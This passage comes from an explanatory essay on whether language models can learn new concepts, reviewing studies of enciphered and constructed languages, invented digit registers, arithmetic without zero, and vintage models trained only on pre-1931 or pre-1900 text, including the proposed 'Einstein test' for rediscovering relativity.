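Later studies disguised languages to reduce the role of prior exposure. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) enciphered the letters of Manchu, an endangered language of northeast China, so that models couldn't draw on any Manchu they had seen. Most of the models' ability to translate came from the prompt. With ordinary Manchu, a full dictionary raised GPT-4o's chrF score from 21.9 to 32.7, and ten similar example sentences added another point. Grammar excerpts hardly helped.

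Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) reached a more favourable result in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*. They enciphered French and Latin so that the grammar stayed regular but the model couldn't decode the text, and wrote grammar books for the resulting languages. Their test included words that appeared in none of the books' examples, so a model had to apply the rule. They found that models could learn from explanations, but less well as the grammar became more complex. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on worked reasoning about French-based languages improved its results, but the improvement carried over poorly to more complex or unfamiliar kinds of grammar.

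Petty and colleagues generated pairs of artificial languages with new vocabularies, so at least the words were unfamiliar to the models. They gave each model the complete rules and required an exactly correct translation. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from hundreds of rules towards the several thousand that a human language might need, and also fell for sentences longer than about 20 words. Most of the models' errors were wrong, invented or untranslated words.

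Some unfamiliar features affected GPT-5's performance much more than others. When the prompt stated the word-order rule, GPT-5 did about as well with object-verb-subject order, which is found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages, as with English order. It did worse when verbs in the target language had endings that agreed with their subjects, and worse still when the language used Hebrew letters with vowel marks.

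Training can also make models better at using such prompts. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained small models to translate with a dictionary, examples and grammar excerpts in the prompt, rewarding them for higher chrF scores. On five languages left out of this training, including Kalamang, Qwen3-4B's average score rose from 18 to 27 out of 100. Training the same model to reproduce correct translations lowered the average to 9, although that method worked better on the languages used in training.

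"Unseen" here means absent from the extra training. Two of the five languages, Wolof and Guarani, have millions of speakers, and Aycock and colleagues assume that models' pretraining data included Guarani. For translation into Kalamang, Šnajdr and colleagues found that removing the dictionary from both training and testing lowered the score by 8.4 points, while removing the examples lowered it by 7.3 and removing the grammar by only 1.5.

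Together, these studies suggest that models can apply written rules, but that vocabulary is the bigger obstacle in a real language, and that models learn both rules and vocabulary more easily from examples. Each test sentence has an English version or an artificial counterpart with the same structure, so the studies test only meanings that English can express, and a model could score 100 on all of them without acquiring a new concept.

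### Rare styles and new combinations

Changing the style of a text is a milder version of this problem, since the language stays the same. In *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models* (2021), Reif, Ippolito and colleagues asked models to make sentences "more melodramatic", for example, or to add a metaphor. Their prompts contained examples of other kinds of rewriting but none of the kind requested. Human judges rated the results almost as highly as rewrites by people.

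This shows that a model can apply a known style to a new sentence. A melodramatic tax form would combine two things that are common in the training text, as the *Skill-Mix* tasks did with rhetorical devices and topics. A rare style is a different problem, because the training text may contain only a few samples of it and no name for it. *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet* (2025) tested this with samples from more than 400 ordinary writers. Models could approximate a person's style in news and email, which have firm conventions, but they struggled with blogs and forum posts. To imitate one blogger, a model has to infer the writer's habits from the few posts in the prompt, without the thousands of training examples that a word like "melodramatic" draws on.

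## Writing by rules that no human language follows

A model that translates into Kalamang or Klingon can learn from samples, such as a Kalamang dictionary in its prompt or Klingon fans' writing in its training text. The sceptics' argument about registers, however, concerns a form that nobody has ever used. The direct test is to describe such a form to a model in plain English, without sample sentences, and see what it writes.

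### Five models and no sample sentences

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, ran this test with three families of invented rules. They used GPT-4o (which their appendix lists as GPT-4), OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They counted Qwen3 as two models, one that wrote out its reasoning before answering and one that answered directly. Llama 3 was a base model, meaning it had only been pretrained. Each of the five models gave 50 separate answers to each rule. All date from April 2025 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

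To check for contamination, the researchers ran 19 searches in each of eight public training corpora. Two were for general phrases, and the one for "conlang" or "constructed language" found more than 420,000 matches in a single corpus. The other 17 were for material from the tasks, and only one found anything. That search was for a paraphrase of the rule that zero stands for a space, and the matching pages the researchers looked at were about embroidery files and email links. They also used a program that finds the longest matching passage in a corpus and reports which token came next. For 12 variants of the translation tasks, the program's top-ranked token was part of the right answer only once.

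Memorised answers are therefore very unlikely, though the corpora are only proxies for the undisclosed training text of GPT-4o and Qwen. During early trials, ChatGPT also seemed to reproduce fragments of a rule weeks after the researchers had tried it. Although these particular rules were new, the models had already been exposed to the general idea of an invented language.

### Using rare letters and merely seeing them

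The first family had three prompts, each asking for a story of about 20 sentences. The first asked for an ordinary story. The second listed 65 letter pairs that are rare in English, such as QT, ZP and VF, mentioned that a language could be built from them, and asked for a story in English. The third gave the same list and asked for a story in the language built from those pairs.

The second and third prompts had very different effects, which would not be expected if models merely echoed unusual material in their prompts. When GPT-4o wrote in the new language, the listed pairs made up a median of 0.57 of the letter pairs in its stories. When it had only seen the list, the median was 0.002, and in ordinary stories it was 0. OLMo and the reasoning version of Qwen showed the same pattern, with medians of 0.71 and 0.63 in the new language and at most about 0.02 after only seeing the list. A share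 of 1 is hard to reach even for a model that follows the rule, because joining listed pairs can create unlisted ones. For example, putting VF and PX together in one word creates FP.

The base Llama model's median was 0.0004 in the new language and 0 when given the list, a difference that could easily be chance. The model often failed to treat the prompt as a request. Across the tasks, it sometimes repeated the instructions over and over, and one answer was a list of commands for loading Python software.

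This task shows that most of the models distinguished between using the letters and seeing them. It is weak evidence that they could write in a new register, because the rule doesn't give the words meanings. A program that picked pairs from the list at random would do well on this measure, and nobody could translate its output back.

In the second family, the language was English with an extra, irrelevant verb in every clause, marked with the ending "-qw", as in "The sun rose studyqw over the horizon." The researchers measured how similar the marked verb was in meaning to the nearest other verb, with 1 meaning identical. When told only that the extra verb was irrelevant, the models mostly chose near-synonyms, with a median similarity of 0.90. Also telling them that the verb should feel random lowered the median to 0.20. Even the base model's median fell, from 0.87 to 0.34, though it produced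 far fewer marked verbs than the others.

The models did not always put the ending on the right verb. GPT-4o did in "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", but it produced only about half as many marked verbs under the stricter instruction.

### A sentence in digits

The third family is the most informative because its tasks have answer keys. In one of them, the model had to translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language of digits and punctuation. The prompt spelled out the digits as words, so the model could not copy any part of the answer. Its main rules were:

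- Zero is the space between words, and a dash ends a sentence.
- Three is a pronoun, seven is "father", eight is "cat" and nine is "to be".
- Five makes a pronoun or a parent female, but on a verb it marks the past tense.
- Four makes a pronoun possessive, and six does the same for other words.
- On a verb, an exclamation mark shows a positive emotion and a hashtag a negative one.

"Her" is therefore a pronoun (3) that is female (5) and possessive (4). The rest of the first sentence works in the same way:

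| Her | space | mother's | space | cat | space | was happy | end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 354 | 0 | 756 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 95! | - |

With the second sentence added, the key is 354075608095!-3408607095#-. In the outputs that Zimmerman and colleagues list, the reasoning version of Qwen gave exactly this string 4 times out of 50, and no other model gave it. Luck can't explain even one match, because choosing 26 characters at random from the ten digits and three punctuation marks would produce the key about once in 10<sup>29</sup> tries.

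Counting only exact matches is also a little harsh. In three more answers, Qwen wrote 9!5 and 9#5 instead of 95! and 95#, and the only other mismatch was a space after the first dash. According to the prompt, the exclamation mark "attaches to the verb stem directly", so Qwen's order is arguably the better reading. Qwen's most common mistake was leaving out the 4 in "her", which a reader who knew the rules could easily correct.

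The other models mostly failed in the ways that sceptics predict. GPT-4o often reverted to English, writing strings such as "7054cat5be5!", and Llama produced long loops of digits.

The other translation task used letters. The model had to translate "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled." from one invented language into another with a different word order. The tense endings also changed meaning, with "-qw" marking the past in the first language and the future in the second. The prompt contained no sample sentence in the second language, but it gave one word, "vfmqimqiJohn", which means John's grandfather (literally "he-before-before-John"). From this the model had to work out that Mary's mother is "pxmqiMary", or "she-before-Mary".

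Qwen usually worked this out when it reasoned first. One of its answers matched the answer key exactly, and at least a dozen others were wrong only because they dropped the last letter of a verb root. GPT-4o often copied the example's pattern without adapting it, writing "vfmqimqiMary", which means Mary's grandfather.

The table gives the median similarity between each model's answers and the key, based on short runs of characters. Identical strings score 1.

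| Model | Letters | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, reasoning first | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3, answering directly | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Llama 3 (base) | 0.39 | 0 |

Zimmerman and colleagues point out that every model beat random strings on the letter task. But a model can do that by copying the sentence in the prompt, which shares "Mary" and both verb roots with the correct answer. Some of Llama's answers were that sentence unchanged. The digit task prevents this kind of copying, and the two weakest models' median scores on it were zero.

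### What a few exact matches establish

The sceptics' argument about registers covers all models, so one model's success refutes it if luck and memory can't explain that success. Four exact answers in digits meet this condition. They also count against the strong "stochastic parrot" claim, since no stored passage contained the answer.

The matches do not show that models can do this reliably, as Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge. Four in 50 is a low rate for two short sentences, and a useful register would need far longer texts. Zimmerman and colleagues argue that the model must represent what the instructions mean. This is plausible for the digit task, but the matches do not show what happened inside the model, and the study did not examine any model's internal activity.

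The results are also weak evidence about next-token prediction alone. All the exact matches came from a model that had received further training, including reinforcement learning, and that reasoned before answering. The same model got none when it answered without written reasoning. The base model is the fairest test of prediction alone, and its only clear sign of following a rule was in its choice of irrelevant verbs. Its other failures are ambiguous too, because a base model may be able to apply a rule but not recognise from the prompt that it should.

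### Models that design the language themselves

*ConlangCrafter* (Alper, Yanuka and colleagues, 2025) had models write the rules of a new language as well as follow them. The system describes the language's sounds first, then its grammar, then its vocabulary. For the sounds and again for the grammar, the model writes a checklist of ten features with five options each. For word order, the options might include putting the verb first or last. A random number generator picks one option per feature, and the model writes a description that fits the choices. The model then corrects any contradictions it finds. Finally, it translates English sentences into the language, inventing any missing words or rules.

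Another model, OpenAI's o3, recorded 16 basic features of each language, such as its word order and whether it uses tones. The diversity score is the average share of these features on which two languages differ, so a pair that differs on 8 of the 16 scores 0.5. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, languages from the full system scored 0.58, compared with 0.26 for languages generated from a single prompt. Natural languages scored 0.43.

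Following the rules consistently was much harder. Each language had ten test sentences, and o3 judged whether each translation obeyed the language's rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations did so 54% of the time with the full system and 32% with the single prompt. With the full system, Gemini 2.5 Flash's translations did so 38% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. If mistakes are independent, a model with a 54% success rate would translate five sentences in a row without an error about one time in twenty.

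Two linguistics students spent about 35 hours checking the results for one model. Their consistency scores had a correlation of 0.68 with o3's, though they could see o3's verdicts while scoring. They were generally more lenient than o3, so the true rates may be somewhat higher.

The diversity score may also make the models look more inventive than they were, since the random number generator made many of the choices. Raising the sampling temperature instead gave nearly as much variety but lowered consistency from 43% to 34%. The individual features were mostly familiar to linguists, but the combinations were new. On average, even the most similar natural language matched a generated one on only about 56% of features.

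Users can ask for stranger designs. One request produced a language without consonants, and another produced a language for alien cephalopods that uses colours and tentacle gestures instead of sounds. Alper and colleagues did not measure how faithfully the system follows such requests. They suggest that models may lack the insight to invent the kind of new philosophical ideas that have inspired some human language designers.

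### Learning an unnatural language from examples

Noam Chomsky and others have claimed that language models learn "impossible" languages, which people supposedly could not learn, as easily as real ones, and so can teach us nothing about human language. To test whether models learn both equally easily, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, altered a small English corpus in different ways and trained a new GPT-2 model on each version.

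Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, and others reversed all or part of it. The most subtle versions moved a marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural. In the version closest to English, the marker came right after the verb, and in another it came four words later. In a third version, it came four tokens later, which could put it in the middle of a word such as "bookshelf".

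The models predicted the English-like versions best. Random shuffles were the hardest, followed by shuffles that used one fixed order for all sentences of the same length. Reversed sentences were only slightly harder than the English-like version, and moving the marker made very little difference overall. A closer test showed that models learned to predict the marker four words or tokens after the verb, but less confidently than when it came immediately after. All three kinds of model tracked the subject internally in much the same way.

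Part of this result follows from the experiment's design. There are about 3.6 million ways to order ten different words, so shuffling them at random can add up to 1.5 nats per word to the average log loss, even for a perfect learner. A fixed shuffle or a reversal adds no such randomness, so a higher loss there is better evidence of what is hard for the model to learn. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learns languages more easily when words that help predict each other are close together.

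Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Anything Goes?* (2025) repeated the comparison in several languages and found that GPT-2 usually did better on a real language than on altered versions of it. But GPT-2 did at least as well on some impossible languages as on some real ones, so its performance did not separate the two groups overall. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also concludes that models do not distinguish the two. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that models often learn impossible languages as well as real ones, and that the difficult ones are more complex or random.

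On the other side, *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes comparing closely matched pairs of languages, which would help address this objection. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a large gap for GPT-2, with a final loss of 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on reversed sentences. Since Kallini and colleagues found only a small gap for reversal, the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on data and training.

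None of these studies tests the register argument directly, because each model was trained on a whole corpus of the language it had to learn. They measure which patterns a network learns easily from examples, which is a different task from following a description. A person told to put a marker four words after the verb could do it at once, but might take a long time to notice that rule in a text. A model could likewise be slow to learn a rule from examples and still apply it when given a description.

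The studies may still help predict which described registers will be hard. Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately avoided rules that involve counting or completely break up the links between neighbouring words, so their results don't show whether models can follow descriptions of the languages that were hardest for GPT-2.

### Whether a described register is only English in code

One can object that none of these registers goes beyond human language, because people described all of them in English. In the digit language, 8 means "cat" because the prompt says so. The aliens' language of colours and gestures looks much stranger, but its sample sentence means "Did this being move?" On this view, the model is only recoding human concepts, and its success shows that it can follow instructions.

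Zimmerman and colleagues reply that following instructions and forming abstractions are compatible explanations. Text is full of requests followed by answers, so a model may well have learned a general habit of complying. But that habit alone isn't enough to determine that 5 means "female" after a 7 and "past" after a 9. To apply a new rule, the model has to represent it in some form.

This is a good answer to the claim that models only shuffle surface patterns, but it does not address whether they can represent concepts that text lacks. The digit language expresses less than English. It has one form for "was happy" and "was delighted", so a reader translating it back could not tell which the writer meant.

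Most of the argument about registers holds even if this objection is correct. A register can be new even if everything said in it could also be said in English. Algospeak, which lets social media users discuss banned subjects in substitute words, is also largely a recoding, and people find it useful.

A prompt can also describe a register that makes its users attend to something English lets them ignore. Suppose a grammar required every verb to show whether the speaker would have done the same thing. No human language seems to require this, and a text that followed the rule would contain information that English usually leaves out. The rule would still combine known concepts, since one English sentence can state it. A description can't introduce a concept that existing words can't define, because whoever writes the prompt would first have to define it.

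## Models that were never shown a concept

A prompt that describes a concept supplies that concept to the model. To test whether a model can form a concept for itself, researchers therefore have to keep it out of both the prompt and the training text, then set problems that require it. They have tried both removing a single concept from modern text and training a model only on text from before anybody had the concept.

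### Arithmetic without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tried to remove the concept of zero from a model's training text. They present learning zero after this removal as a simple case of the kind of learning that Fodor thought impossible and that Carey explains with placeholders. They took OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training text, and spelled out most numbers as words. They then discarded every document that still contained mathematical symbols, leaving about 45% of the documents, and trained a network of GPT-2's size, with 124 million weights, to predict the remaining text.

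The researchers then trained the network on 10,000 sums such as 2−1+4+5=10, each with two to four single digits to the left of the equals sign. Every digit was a separate token. Zero never appeared on the left and was never a whole answer, so it occurred only as the last digit of answers such as 10 and 20. They tested the network on 1,000 problems that had zero as the whole answer, such as 3−3, or on the left, such as 2+6+0.

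Three other models went through the same training on sums. One was the same size but was pretrained on unfiltered web text. The other two had no language pretraining, and one of them had only 800,000 weights. All four models learned the sums without zero, but none improved on the problems with zero in 50,000 training steps.

With 64 problems involving zero mixed into the training set, the model pretrained on filtered text got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer such problems to reach a given accuracy than a network of the same size without language pretraining.

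Zeng and colleagues conclude that language helps a network acquire a new mathematical concept. That may be true, but a network that has already learned something often learns the next thing faster than one that starts from random weights. They did not test whether pretraining reduced the number of examples needed by as much for an easier digit, such as five. It is therefore unclear whether anything specific to zero helped, such as having learned how people use the word "nothing", and they leave that question to later work.

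### Whether zero is special

When the researchers withheld each digit other than zero in turn, nine and one were about as hard as zero, while four, five and six were the easiest. In base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, zero, seven and one were the hardest. These results contradict the paper's introduction, which lists as a finding that zero is a special case and that models don't have the same trouble with other digits.

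Zeng and colleagues suggest that nine is hard because adding one to it starts a new column, as adding one to seven does in base 8. But this doesn't explain why two and eight were harder than five. Their other explanation is that the model can interpolate between digits but cannot extrapolate beyond them. The model can treat a missing five like its close neighbours on both sides, but a missing zero or nine has neighbours on only one side. To check this, the researchers counted how many other digits had vectors pointing in roughly the same direction as the missing digit's vector. The count was higher for digits in the middle of the range, as the hypothesis predicts, although the cutoff for "roughly the same" was arbitrary.

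The models' mistakes fit this explanation too. The table covers one training run per digit. The middle column shows what the model wrote when the missing digit was the correct answer. The last column shows which value, substituted for the missing digit in a sum, would explain the model's wrong answers. The percentages are shares of the mistakes.

| Missing digit | Written instead of it | Apparent value in a sum |
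|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 (59%), 1 (12%) | 4 (41%), 5 (35%) |
| 1 | 0 (35%), 2 (33%) | 3 (59%), 2 (22%) |
| 5 | 6 (52%), 4 (48%) | 6 (80%), 4 (9%) |
| 9 | 8 (66%), 5 (16%) | 6 (53%), 5 (37%) |

In a sum, the model mostly treated an unfamiliar digit as if it had a middling value. If 0 was the unfamiliar digit, it would typically have answered 12 or 13 for 2+6+0. When the unfamiliar digit is five, the error is small, because treating five as six changes the sum by only one.

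When the correct answer was zero, the model usually wrote −1 or 1, so it had often worked out roughly the right quantity. But no answer in the training set began with 0, so the loss pushed the model away from starting an answer with 0. This is worse than when a context never occurs in training, because then the loss does not push the model in either direction.

### What the models already had

The filtering left the concept of zero in the pretraining text. The text still had words such as "zero", "none" and "nothing", as well as dates and times, which often contain the digit, but it had no arithmetic in symbols. So the experiment tests whether a model can connect an idea it may already have with a new use of a symbol.

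Models whose training data certainly included zero also failed the test. One was the GPT-2-sized model with unfiltered pretraining. Two others were Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, which had about a billion weights each and were pretrained on text that included arithmetic. For Llama and Pythia, the researchers represented all the digits and signs with new tokens, so the models would have had to recognise zero in an unfamiliar notation. Failing this test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the concept of zero.

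Zero is also fairly easy to define from the rest of the training set. The sums included negative answers, so zero is the whole number missing between −1 and 1. It is also the result of subtracting any number from itself. This makes it a combination of known concepts, one of the four kinds of absence.

People took a long time to treat zero as a number. Babylonian scribes, who counted in sixties, came to use a symbol to tell 3,601 from 61, but they didn't treat it as a number. Zero had much the same role in the models' training data, as a mark that holds a place in 10 and 20. Zeng and colleagues date the origins of zero to 1800 BC and its first formal definition as a number, by the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta, to AD 628. Given that history, it would have been remarkable if a network with 124 million weights had learned to treat zero as a number without help.

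Zeng and colleagues also made the models answer immediately, without writing out any working, although they note that written working greatly improves models' arithmetic. A person who wondered what 2+6+0 meant could list 12, 11, 10 and 9, notice that the last digit goes from 1 to 0, and guess that 0 is one less than 1. Nobody has shown that a large model allowed to write out its reasoning would miss this. The experiment is good evidence about what small networks do by default with a symbol in a new role, but we can infer little from it about the models of late 2026.

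### A model that stops in 1930

Deleting a concept from modern text is difficult because people refer to it in many ways. A vintage model, trained only on text from before a chosen year, avoids this problem for concepts that people thought of later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a vintage model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

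Nobody in 1930 had seen a digital computer, so Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could write Python, a programming language from 1991. Each prompt gave a model some randomly chosen Python functions and a new one to complete. This is a good test of an unfamiliar register because a model can't pass it by writing gibberish.

The researchers gave the models 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Vintage models of several sizes solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, though their results improved slowly with size. Every correct program the vintage models wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

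In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. talkie copied the encoding formula and changed a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this single-character edit suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

It might, but in 100 attempts the model could also have succeeded by chance. A model that copied the example and flipped the sign at random, once in every 50 attempts on average, would solve the problem at least once in 100 attempts 87% of the time. Ruling this out would require knowing how often talkie changed a sign when the task didn't call for it.

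Even if talkie did understand the task, the concepts were not new to it. Julius Caesar used a cipher that shifts letters, and people subtracted to undo addition long before 1930. The training text lacked only Python's notation, and the prompt supplied samples of that. The result is therefore comparable to the Kalamang experiments, with the advantage that talkie is much less likely to have been trained on the language it was tested on.

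Despite its purely historical training text, the vintage model talkie was only modestly good at matching the style of a particular decade on *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past. *Chronologic* suggests that training on a century of text doesn't teach a model to tell the decades apart. At writing passages for a given historical setting, talkie beat GPT-4o, but recent reasoning models did better, with a top score of 71.7%. General ability seems to have helped more than training only on historical text.

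### Old text and bad scans

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin with the same design as talkie and the same amount of computation, but on web pages. The twin did better on average, mostly on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar in basic language understanding and handling numbers. But talkie-lm, the project behind talkie, warns in its software notes that the two training collections also differ in subject matter, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the texts' date.

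Some of the remaining gap probably comes from bad scans. All the training text was originally on paper, and the software that converts photographs of pages into text makes many mistakes. It turned one page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* into a mixture of half-words and stray symbols. In controlled comparisons, training on such scans was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would ruin the experiment.

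Vintage models are also limited by how much people had written. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022 but far less than the K2-Horizon models were trained on. They planned to release a GPT-3-level model first, in the summer of 2026. That September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described talkie, which has 13 billion weights, as one of the largest historical models.

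### Facts from after the cutoff

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. Roosevelt took office in 1933, more than two years after the training text was supposed to end. The model also gave some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Levine and colleagues had filtered the collection for anachronisms, but modern text can enter under a wrong date or in a later editor's introduction and footnotes.

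*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces two leaks in its own vintage model, TypewriterLM, which had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Library records dated some journals and other series by the year they began, so a volume from the 1960s could be mistaken for a Victorian one. Tests involving scientific discoveries are especially vulnerable to this error. The journal *Nature*, for example, began in 1869 and is still published weekly.

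Leakage is hard to measure. Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The version of talkie trained for conversation gave the right year and some correct further information for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for practically none after it. Under a looser standard that ignored the year, it gave correct information on 0.9% of the later events, or about nine. But it also failed on most of the earlier events, which presumably appeared in far more documents, so a model could easily contain a leaked idea that such questions don't bring out.

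Modern influence can also come from training a vintage model to hold conversations. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge talkie's answers, and then trained talkie on conversations with another Claude model. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. To avoid this problem, Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM to answer using only words from a passage published before 1913, apart from a short list of function words such as "the". They still used a modern model to write some of the questions.

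A few leaks about politics hardly affect the Python test, but leaks matter much more in a test of whether a model can arrive at a famous theory, because a single encyclopedia article about that theory could reveal it.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers have generalized this idea into a procedure called the Einstein test. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough without telling the developers in advance, and would collect the knowledge that existed before it. The AI would learn only from that collection. The testers would then describe the problem scientists faced at the time, such as the odd behaviour of light. The AI could ask for experimental results, and experts would supply any that people could have obtained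 then. It would pass if it produced a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one.

Testers would find it hard to describe the problem fairly. If they asked a model trained on text up to 1904 to consider whether distant clocks agree, they would already have done a good part of Einstein's work. If they only asked it to explain some puzzling experiments, the request might be too vague to indicate which of many possible answers they wanted.

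The choice of year also matters. By the end of 1911, Einstein had already published the equivalence of acceleration and gravity, first in 1907 and again in 1911. Zahavy says a language model could not make this leap, but a model trained on a complete collection of physics up to 1911 would have the idea in its training text. The mathematics of curved spaces was also in print. The remaining task was to find the right equations, which was extremely hard but is closer to the deduction that Zahavy expects models to master. A test of the leap itself would need training text that stops before 1907.

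### How much of relativity was already written down

Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, raises the same question more sharply. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light and sent the halves along perpendicular paths. Physicists thought that light travelled through a medium called the ether, and that the Earth's motion through it would make one half arrive slightly later. Michelson and Morley did not find the expected difference. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts that many physicists kept the ether and looked for a reason its effects were hidden. Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether become shorter in the direction of travel.

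In Lorentz's theory, an object with speed $v$ shrinks by the factor

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{v^2}{c^2}}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, a metre rule would measure 80 centimetres. Special relativity gives exactly the same factor. The theories differ in what they take the formula to mean. For Lorentz, the ether squeezed the object, and only clocks at rest in the ether showed the true time. For Einstein there was no true time, and observers in relative motion disagreed about which events happened at once.

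Lorentz's theory, as corrected by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, makes the same predictions as Einstein's. If the Einstein test accepts any theory formally equivalent to the historical one, a model might pass by repeating equations from its training text, without having acquired the new concept. The testers would also have to check what conclusions the model draws from the equations, for example whether it still treats some clocks as right and others as wrong.

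Much of special relativity was therefore already in the text of its day, even apart from the equations. In 1898 Poincaré had questioned whether it made sense to call distant events simultaneous, and by 1904 he had stated the principle that the laws of physics should be the same for all observers in uniform motion. The theory looks more like a missing combination of concepts than a concept that nobody could define from the text. It was still hard to find, since the best physicists in Europe had read the same papers. A model that found it would be an extraordinary result, but weaker evidence than the optimists might hope that models can represent concepts that can't be defined from their text.

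General relativity went further beyond what was already in print. Physicists had a theory of gravity that worked almost perfectly and a branch of geometry that nobody had connected with it. But the mathematics of 1900 was enough to define the curvature of space and time. It is hard to think of a scientific discovery that could not be explained afterwards in terms earlier readers could have learned, since otherwise the discoverer could not have taught it to anyone. These explanations often rely on examples and exercises as well as definitions, as Carey's account of learning about density suggests.

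### An attempt with a model from 1900

The programmer Michael Hla has attempted a version of the test in *Machina Mirabilis*. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues cite it in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) as a recent example of historical reconstruction, in which a model gets only pre-relativity observations and consistency requirements and has to find the principles. Hla's model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion weights and learned from text written up to 1900. That text predates all of Einstein's papers, so the project avoids the problem with 1911.

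Luo and colleagues measured how capable such models are. The table shows their results on two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Training text up to | Weights (billions) | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 | 43% | 28% |
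| talkie | 1930 | 13 | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 | 77% | 52% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions. The modern wording of such tests may be part of the reason. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate common-sense test in the prose of around 1800, GPT-1900's score rose from 32% to 36%, while Qwen's fell from 66% to 54%. But a gain of a few points would still leave GPT-1900 weak at physics.

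If such a model fails to find relativity, almost nobody should change their mind. Suppose the sceptics are certain it will fail, and the optimists give it a 1% chance of succeeding. Someone who thought the two views equally likely would put the sceptics' view at 50.3% after a failure. If the optimists had instead given a much stronger model a 50% chance, its failure would move that person to 67%.

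The state of the training text makes failure still less informative. Conventional scanning software struggles with all but clean, simple layouts, and physics pages are full of fractions, subscripts and Greek letters, so the equations a model most needs are probably among the most damaged parts of the collection. Subject matter and language are also problems. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, though its books also include works of science. Both TypewriterLM and talkie were trained mainly on English text, whereas Einstein did much of his reading in German.

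A useful control would be to ask the model for something that its training text does contain, such as Lorentz's argument for the contraction. A model that cannot reproduce reasoning from its training text will not produce Einstein's, whatever the limits of next-token prediction. Researchers could treat a failure as evidence of those limits only if the model had passed the control.

A success by GPT-1900 would also need careful checking. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla taught it to follow instructions by training it on answers that a modern language model had written freely. Such a model has learned relativity thoroughly, and even its answers about other subjects might reflect some of that theory's ways of reasoning. A vague remark about light coming in packets or gravity resembling acceleration would be especially hard to interpret, because a reader who knows the right answer can easily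 read it into a loosely worded paragraph. The remark would count as evidence of a concept only if it led to correct predictions about new cases.

### Hiding the answer from a model that has read it

Instead of using a weak vintage model, researchers can give a strong modern one a disguised version of a discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as conceptual puzzles without technical terms, and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. These discoveries are usually in the models' training data, so the method depends on the models not recognising them.

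*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion weights had to identify which of two competing explanations from the history of science reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair was Einstein's and Lorentz's accounts of moving bodies. The researchers then replaced every name and label with an arbitrary one, and in a further version they also left out the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. Each version had 12 trials per historical episode, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

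| Competing explanations | Names left in | Names replaced | Statistics also removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two made-up cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |

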